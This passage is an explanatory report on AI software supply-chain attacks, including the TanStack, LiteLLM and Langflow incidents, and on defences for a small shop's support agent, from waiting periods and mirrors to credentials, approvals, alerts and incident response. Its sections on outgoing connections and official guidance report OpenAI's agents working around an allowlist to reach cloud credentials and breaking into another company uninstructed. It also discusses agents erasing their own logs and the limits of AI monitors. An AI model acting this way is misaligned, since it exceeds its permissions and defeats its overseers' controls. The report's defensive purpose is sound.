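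Checking where software comes from is most useful for automated systems. Malicious code from the TanStack attack ran on build machines at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, at 19:21 UTC, about a minute after the first upload and too soon for a human reviewer to have responded. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company replaced all but one of its exposed credentials. A criminal used the remaining one to copy all its repositories and then demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs didn't pay.

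Most developers hadn't adopted waiting periods before the TanStack attack. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covered 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. By the end of April 2026, ten months after Dependabot's waiting period became generally available, 135 of them (9%) had used it. The most common choice was seven days, and none of the 135 repositories had abandoned the feature completely.

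Of the 75 repositories that adopted a waiting period purely for security, 43 did so because a program that checks for risky settings warned them. Warnings therefore seem to work, but making the waiting period the default would probably work better.

The Dependabot setting covers only updates that Dependabot proposes. A developer or coding agent installing a package directly can still get a version published a minute ago. The shop's team should therefore set the waiting period in its package manager too.

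Waiting to install a release is dangerous when it fixes a security flaw. Attackers began exploiting the second Langflow flaw 20 hours after its announcement, so a seven-day wait for a fix could leave a server exposed to six days of attacks. *YUL* (2026), which deals with coding agents, stresses that outdated packages expose projects to flaws that attackers already exploit. The team needs a way to install urgent fixes early, preferably after confirming them in the project's security advisory. It shouldn't rely on the release notes alone, since an attacker can describe malware as a security fix.

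Delaying ordinary updates often does little harm. The last safe version of most affected TanStack packages dated from 15 March, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). For those packages, a developer following a seven-day rule on 11 May would already have had that version and would have missed no genuine update.

Waiting to install new packages gives security companies and outside researchers time to find malware, although it doesn't help against malware they can't recognise. Security companies examine new packages without installing them on real systems, and an outside researcher found the TanStack malware. If everyone waited, some malware might still go undiscovered, because McMahon found the March LiteLLM malware only when it crashed a computer.

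### Keeping approved copies

A company can go further and let its machines install only from an internal mirror, a private store of approved packages and models. To add a model, an employee would download one revision, check its signature if it has one, scan it, test it in isolation, and save the whole folder with its hashes. The company's servers would then load that copy and never contact the public hub.

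This stops a publisher, or an attacker who takes over an abandoned account name, from replacing the files later. The shop would also keep working if Hugging Face went offline or removed the model.

A mirror that automatically copies whatever developers request is much less useful than a carefully managed one, because it may fetch a malicious release and keep serving it after the public index has removed the original. Even a carefully managed mirror goes out of date, so somebody has to add security fixes and delete anything that turns out to be malicious.

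Servers should also check the files as they load them, since an intruder could alter the approved copy. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes an open-source tool that checks a model's signature before a Kubernetes program starts, but only for programs that an administrator has marked. A four-person team with a few models would probably need only a protected storage folder and a short list of hashes.

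### What LiteLLM changed after March

LiteLLM's developers adopted or planned many of these measures after the first attack. Dholakia and Jaff set out a new release process with separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. A compromised scanner would have no access to the publishing credentials. They also started moving to trusted publishing on PyPI, so the pipeline wouldn't need a permanent token.

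To protect the pipeline from malicious updates, they pinned the GitHub Actions it uses and planned a waiting period for new package versions. They also deleted about 6,000 old source code branches that an attacker might have misused, and added zizmor, a program that warns about unpinned dependencies and exposed credentials.

LiteLLM gave users more ways to check what they had downloaded. It compared its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the corresponding source code and published their SHA-256 hashes. On 30 March it announced version 1.83.0, the first from the new pipeline. It now signs its Docker images and recommends fetching the public key from one fixed commit rather than from a release label, because someone who could move the label could supply a different key.

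These measures addressed the causes of the March attack and seem to have made the October attack harder, but they couldn't stop an attacker who had the owner's GitHub token. Because LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the October malware, a user who checked the signature would have found it valid. The users who escaped had pinned an earlier version or waited a few hours before updating.

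## Limiting and detecting the damage

Even a team that checks where its software comes from may install malware. The harm then depends mostly on what data the malware can read and where it can send that data. Developers decide both, often without realizing it, when they choose where a program runs and which keys it gets.

### Loading untrusted models and data

To protect a developer's keys, an untrusted model needs to run in a container or virtual machine that has the model files but no home folder, credentials or internet connection. Loading the model in a separate process isn't enough, because the new process inherits the developer's access. The shop's software would send the model the text of each email and receive only a label in return.

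Malicious code in the model could still run in the isolated program, but it would have no keys to steal and no way to send anything out. Even a cryptocurrency miner would earn nothing, since it couldn't report its work. The isolated program has to return the label as plain text, though, because if it returned a pickled object and the main program loaded it, malicious code could run in the main program too.

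The shop can also open a pickle model once, on an isolated machine, and save its weights as safetensors. Hostile code could corrupt the weights during the conversion, but loading the new file wouldn't run any code. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), an Australian-led joint guide also published by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), recommends weights-only formats because they rarely have significant drawbacks. It also advises keeping outside datasets on dedicated isolated systems until someone has tested them. Hugging Face's workers, by contrast, opened strangers' datasets with live credentials in their environment.

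Isolation doesn't stop a poisoned chat template, because the harm comes through the model's answers. Malware can also escape from a badly configured container, as one version of the fake Qwen2 malware tried to do. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a container, but connecting it to a graphics processor can be harder. For developers, the main drawbacks of isolation are slower debugging and the work of setting up access to files and hardware.

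### Keeping AI platforms off the public internet

The shop can put its workflow builder and model server on a private network that staff reach through a VPN, an encrypted connection that requires a login. Someone scanning the internet for Langflow or Ollama would then not find the shop's servers. For a four-person team, the main inconvenience is an extra login.

If the shop also has a chatbot on its website, the chatbot has to stay public. But the developers could put a small program in front of it that accepts only a visitor's message and passes it to one fixed workflow. Attackers exploited Langflow's second flaw by submitting their own workflow definitions, which this program would discard.

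A private network doesn't stop malware that the team installs on it, or a web page that attacks Ray through a developer's browser. The servers still need logins and security fixes, and attackers are leaving teams less time to install the fixes. On 30 November 2026, CISA reported numerous US incidents involving toolkits that let AI agents carry out attacks (Geller, 2026, *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*). One of the toolkits was ARTEX, which built the fake Llama model in November. CISA said the toolkits exploit the same weaknesses as earlier attacks but let attackers try more targets more quickly (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

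### Restricting outgoing connections

Most malware has to send stolen data somewhere or fetch another program. A network gateway can prevent this by letting each server contact only a short list of domains. The support agent needs to contact little besides its router and email service. Such a list would have stopped the March LiteLLM malware from sending credentials to the attackers' lookalike domain. It would also have blocked most cryptocurrency mining and reverse shells.

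It wouldn't stop malware that uses a permitted service. The Nx malware uploaded stolen credentials to GitHub, the ARTEX agent's malware used Hugging Face, and postmark-mcp sent copies of emails through Postmark itself. The shop could remove the Hugging Face route by loading models from its own storage, so that the live server never needs to contact the site.

Attackers can also look for a way around a list of permitted web addresses. Elastic notes that OpenAI's agents did so at Hugging Face after such a list blocked their early attempts to get cloud credentials.

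An allowlist that includes PyPI also lets in any malicious package on PyPI. In the opinion piece *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), Mario Vuksan similarly argues that NVIDIA's new safety platform for agents, which enforces rules from outside the agent, still needs information about what it lets through.

Strict allowlists are easiest to maintain on servers, which contact the same few services every day. On a laptop, they would block a new tool or website every few hours until somebody approved it. Many teams will therefore leave laptops less restricted, although laptops often hold the most valuable keys.

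### Narrow and short-lived credentials

Developers can limit what a credential gives access to, how much can be spent with it and how long it lasts. If the key that LiteLLM's developers leaked in May had expired after an hour, it would have been useless to the October attacker. A GitHub token limited to one repository would have given that attacker much less access.

Some services offer only permanent keys, which a team can replace on a schedule. If the team replaces a key every 90 days, a thief who steals it at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average, assuming nobody notices the theft. For a token that lasts an hour, the average is 30 minutes.

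A thief can still run up a large bill before a thirty-minute token expires. In CrowdStrike's LLMjacking case, the thief made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, which would cost about £2,000 if each request cost a penny. A daily spending limit of £20 would have prevented about 99% of that cost, provided the thief couldn't raise the limit. Short token lifetimes also do little against malware that is still running, because it can request a new token whenever the old one expires.

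Permissions can also become outdated while a program is running. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies in five countries, describes an invented case much like the shop's. A company's agent sorts support tickets and uses an outside scheduling component, which receives broad access at start-up. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on the original permission check. The attacker reaches customers' accounts and then the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permission for each request and separating the agents from one another would limit the attack.

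These measures take more work than the others. Developers have to create a separate identity for each program, and a long job can fail when its token expires halfway through.

### Approving an agent's riskier actions

A person who has to approve refunds could notice an agent trying to refund £150 for a £15 mug. The agent software, rather than the model, should determine when approval is needed, because an attacker who can influence the model could make it skip that step. In their agent guidance, the agencies also say that designers or operators should make that decision. They recommend limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which suggests that the shop's agent should prepare refunds but not issue them.

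Approval doesn't stop hostile code that acts without a tool call, such as an infostealer in a package. It also didn't reveal the hidden recipient in postmark-mcp, because the tool added the address after the agent made its request. A busy developer could also easily approve a package name with two letters swapped.

Approving actions takes people's time and attention. Suppose the shop answers 200 emails a day and each approval takes 30 seconds. Approving every reply would take 100 minutes a day, and the reviewer would probably soon stop reading carefully. If only one email in ten led to a refund, approving just the refunds would take ten minutes.

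### What one malicious package could reach

An example from the shop's setup, with illustrative numbers, shows the combined effect. Suppose a package in the support agent turns malicious and runs on a developer's laptop, in the build pipeline and on the live server.

At first, the team has eight credentials: a router key, a mail token, the order database's password, a refund key, a model-hub token, a cloud administrator key, a code-repository token and an SSH key for the live server. All eight are on the laptop. The pipeline's tests use the real services, so the pipeline has every credential except the SSH key. The live agent has the first five on that list.

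The team then makes three changes:

1. Developers run the project in a container that has only the project's folder and a test router key with a small spending limit.
2. The pipeline installs and tests packages in a step with no credentials. A separate step, which never runs the project's code, gets a temporary token to release the result.
3. The live agent gets a router key with a daily limit, a mail token that can only send, and a token for a small internal program. That program looks up one order at a time and passes refund requests to a person.

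| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Credentials on the laptop that the package can read | 8 | 1 |
| Credentials in the build pipeline | 7 | 0 |
| Credentials on the live agent | 5 | 3 |
| Different credentials in total | 8 | 4 |
| Systems those credentials open | 8 | 3 |

The improvement is greater than the totals show because the remaining credentials give much less access. With the original password, the malware could copy the records of all 40,000 customers in a few minutes. If the internal program allows 100 lookups an hour, the malware could copy at most 2,400 orders in a day.

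The malware could still read every email the agent handles and send copies through the mail service. The laptop's figure also depends on developers never installing the package outside the container. The March LiteLLM malware reached McMahon's computer through a code editor's plugin, which might have run outside a container set up for the project.

The first two changes remove most of the exposure and require no paid product, so they are probably the best place for a small team to start.

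### Signs of an attack on AI systems

A program that loads a model mostly reads files and does arithmetic, so starting a command shell or a download tool is suspicious. Elastic recommends an alert for this on machines that process models or datasets. Some model software legitimately starts a compiler to prepare code for a graphics processor, so the team first has to learn which programs its loaders normally start. The alert would also miss malware that does everything within Python. A second alert, for loaders that read cloud or SSH credentials, can catch some of that malware.

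Unexpected outgoing traffic is easier to notice on a model server than on a laptop. If the server loads its models from local storage, connections to unfamiliar domains and uploads to Hugging Face deserve attention. Connections to model providers are so common on developers' machines that they are weak evidence of an attack by themselves.

A stolen model key often shows up as a change in usage. The shop would normally make about 1,000 requests a day, at five per email, so the LLMjacking thief's two minutes of requests would equal 200 days of its traffic. Smaller signs can come first, such as failed requests to models the team has never used, or a key's first use from another country. A thief who adds only 5% to the shop's usage might go unnoticed for months.

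With little effort, the team can also plant a fake cloud key on the server and receive a warning if anyone tries to use it. False alarms should be rare because no legitimate program needs the key, but a thief may never try it.

AI agents can also reveal themselves by repeating commands that have already worked, or by following a skilled exploit with a malformed command. Elastic advises using such behaviour as supporting evidence, since a careless person might do the same.

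There is little independent evidence of how well these alerts work. Elastic matched its rules to the Hugging Face intrusion after the details were public, and it demonstrated one of its tools on mock data. It gave no detection or false-alarm rates, and noted that custom agent software might evade the rules.

Alerts are also of limited use if nobody reads them. Security practitioners told Zurier that a rural hospital or a water utility may have only a few IT staff and nobody watching overnight. The shop is in the same position, so it could set its software to respond automatically to the clearest signs, for example by disabling a router key that exceeds its hourly limit.

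### What to do after an infection

The order of the response matters because a hasty repair can give the attacker new keys or destroy the evidence of what they took.

1. **Isolate the affected systems.** The team should cut the machine's network connections but leave it switched on, because some evidence exists only in memory. It should also stop the agent and pause the build pipeline. If someone is using a stolen key at that moment, the team should disable it immediately.
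2. **Preserve evidence.** The team should copy the machine's memory and disk, along with the logs from the router, cloud account and pipeline. The lockfile and the suspicious package are useful too. Some services delete their logs after a few days, and an agent with permission to change its own logs could erase them.
3. **Revoke and replace credentials.** The team should do this from a clean computer and include everything the malware could have read, even if there is no sign that anyone used it. It also has to cancel tokens and accounts the attacker created with the stolen credentials. A single missed credential was enough for the thief at Grafana Labs.
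4. **Rebuild the systems.** Deleting the package isn't enough, since the March LiteLLM malware could install a separate backdoor. The team should rebuild from a clean image, use a package version from before the attack, and compare its model files with their saved hashes.
5. **Trace downstream users.** The team should find out who received software built during the infection and whose messages or orders the malware could read. It also has to remove the package from internal mirrors and saved container images, or another server may install it again.

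These steps go faster if the team has already agreed who may take the agent offline without asking anyone else. According to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026), CISA urged such advance authorisation, and the FBI gave similar advice on 1 December. The shop could cover most of this with a page listing each credential, how to cancel it and who can do so. The team also needs a way to stop the agent, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised in July.

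### What official guidance covers

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other agencies published several relevant documents in 2026.

| Subject | Date | Main agencies |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chains | 6 March | Australian Signals Directorate, NSA, UK NCSC |
| Adopting AI agents | 30 April to 1 May | Australian Signals Directorate, CISA, NSA, UK NCSC |
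| Incidents during AI training and testing | October | NIST, NSA, CISA |
| Attacks that use AI agents | 30 November | CISA |

All four are advice. NSA (2026) encouraged organisations to follow the agent guidance but did not require it. CISA can set deadlines for federal civilian agencies, such as the three days it gave them to deal with the Ray flaw, but these don't bind a private shop. If the shop is in Britain, data-protection law requires it to report a breach of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

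The March guidance is the most relevant to choosing models, datasets and packages, while the agent guidance covers permissions and approval in more detail. Both recommend giving software only the access it needs. The October document is mainly for companies that train or test very capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends strict lists of permitted connections, a monitored gateway and single-use machines.

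The October document would cover agents that break into another company without being instructed to, as OpenAI's did. It would mostly not cover a poisoned chat template, because the agencies treat actions caused by an attacker's hidden prompt or a deliberately backdoored model as instructed.

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October practices leave victims exposed. The criticism is partly fair because the document is written for the companies running the agents, although one of its ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. A company in Hugging Face's position would still need its own plan.

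The agencies also differ on how much to rely on AI for supervision. The agent guidance suggests using a second agent to check new tasks, alongside human oversight. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the October document warns against relying only on AI monitors. It also reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, told Congress that leading developers depend almost entirely on such monitors because there is too much data for people to read.

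Guidance on responding to attacks against AI systems is less developed. NIST revised its general guide to incident response in 2025, and Nelson (2026) discussed possible additions in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* in May 2026. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in October 2025.

The March and agent guides recommend dozens of measures without estimating how much each one costs to adopt or how much it reduces break-ins. The agencies admit that the effectiveness of AI security tools "can be hard to verify" and that gaps in current tests make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Researchers could get better evidence by placing harmless imitations of known malware in volunteers' systems and counting the credentials they reach before and after each measure is adopted.
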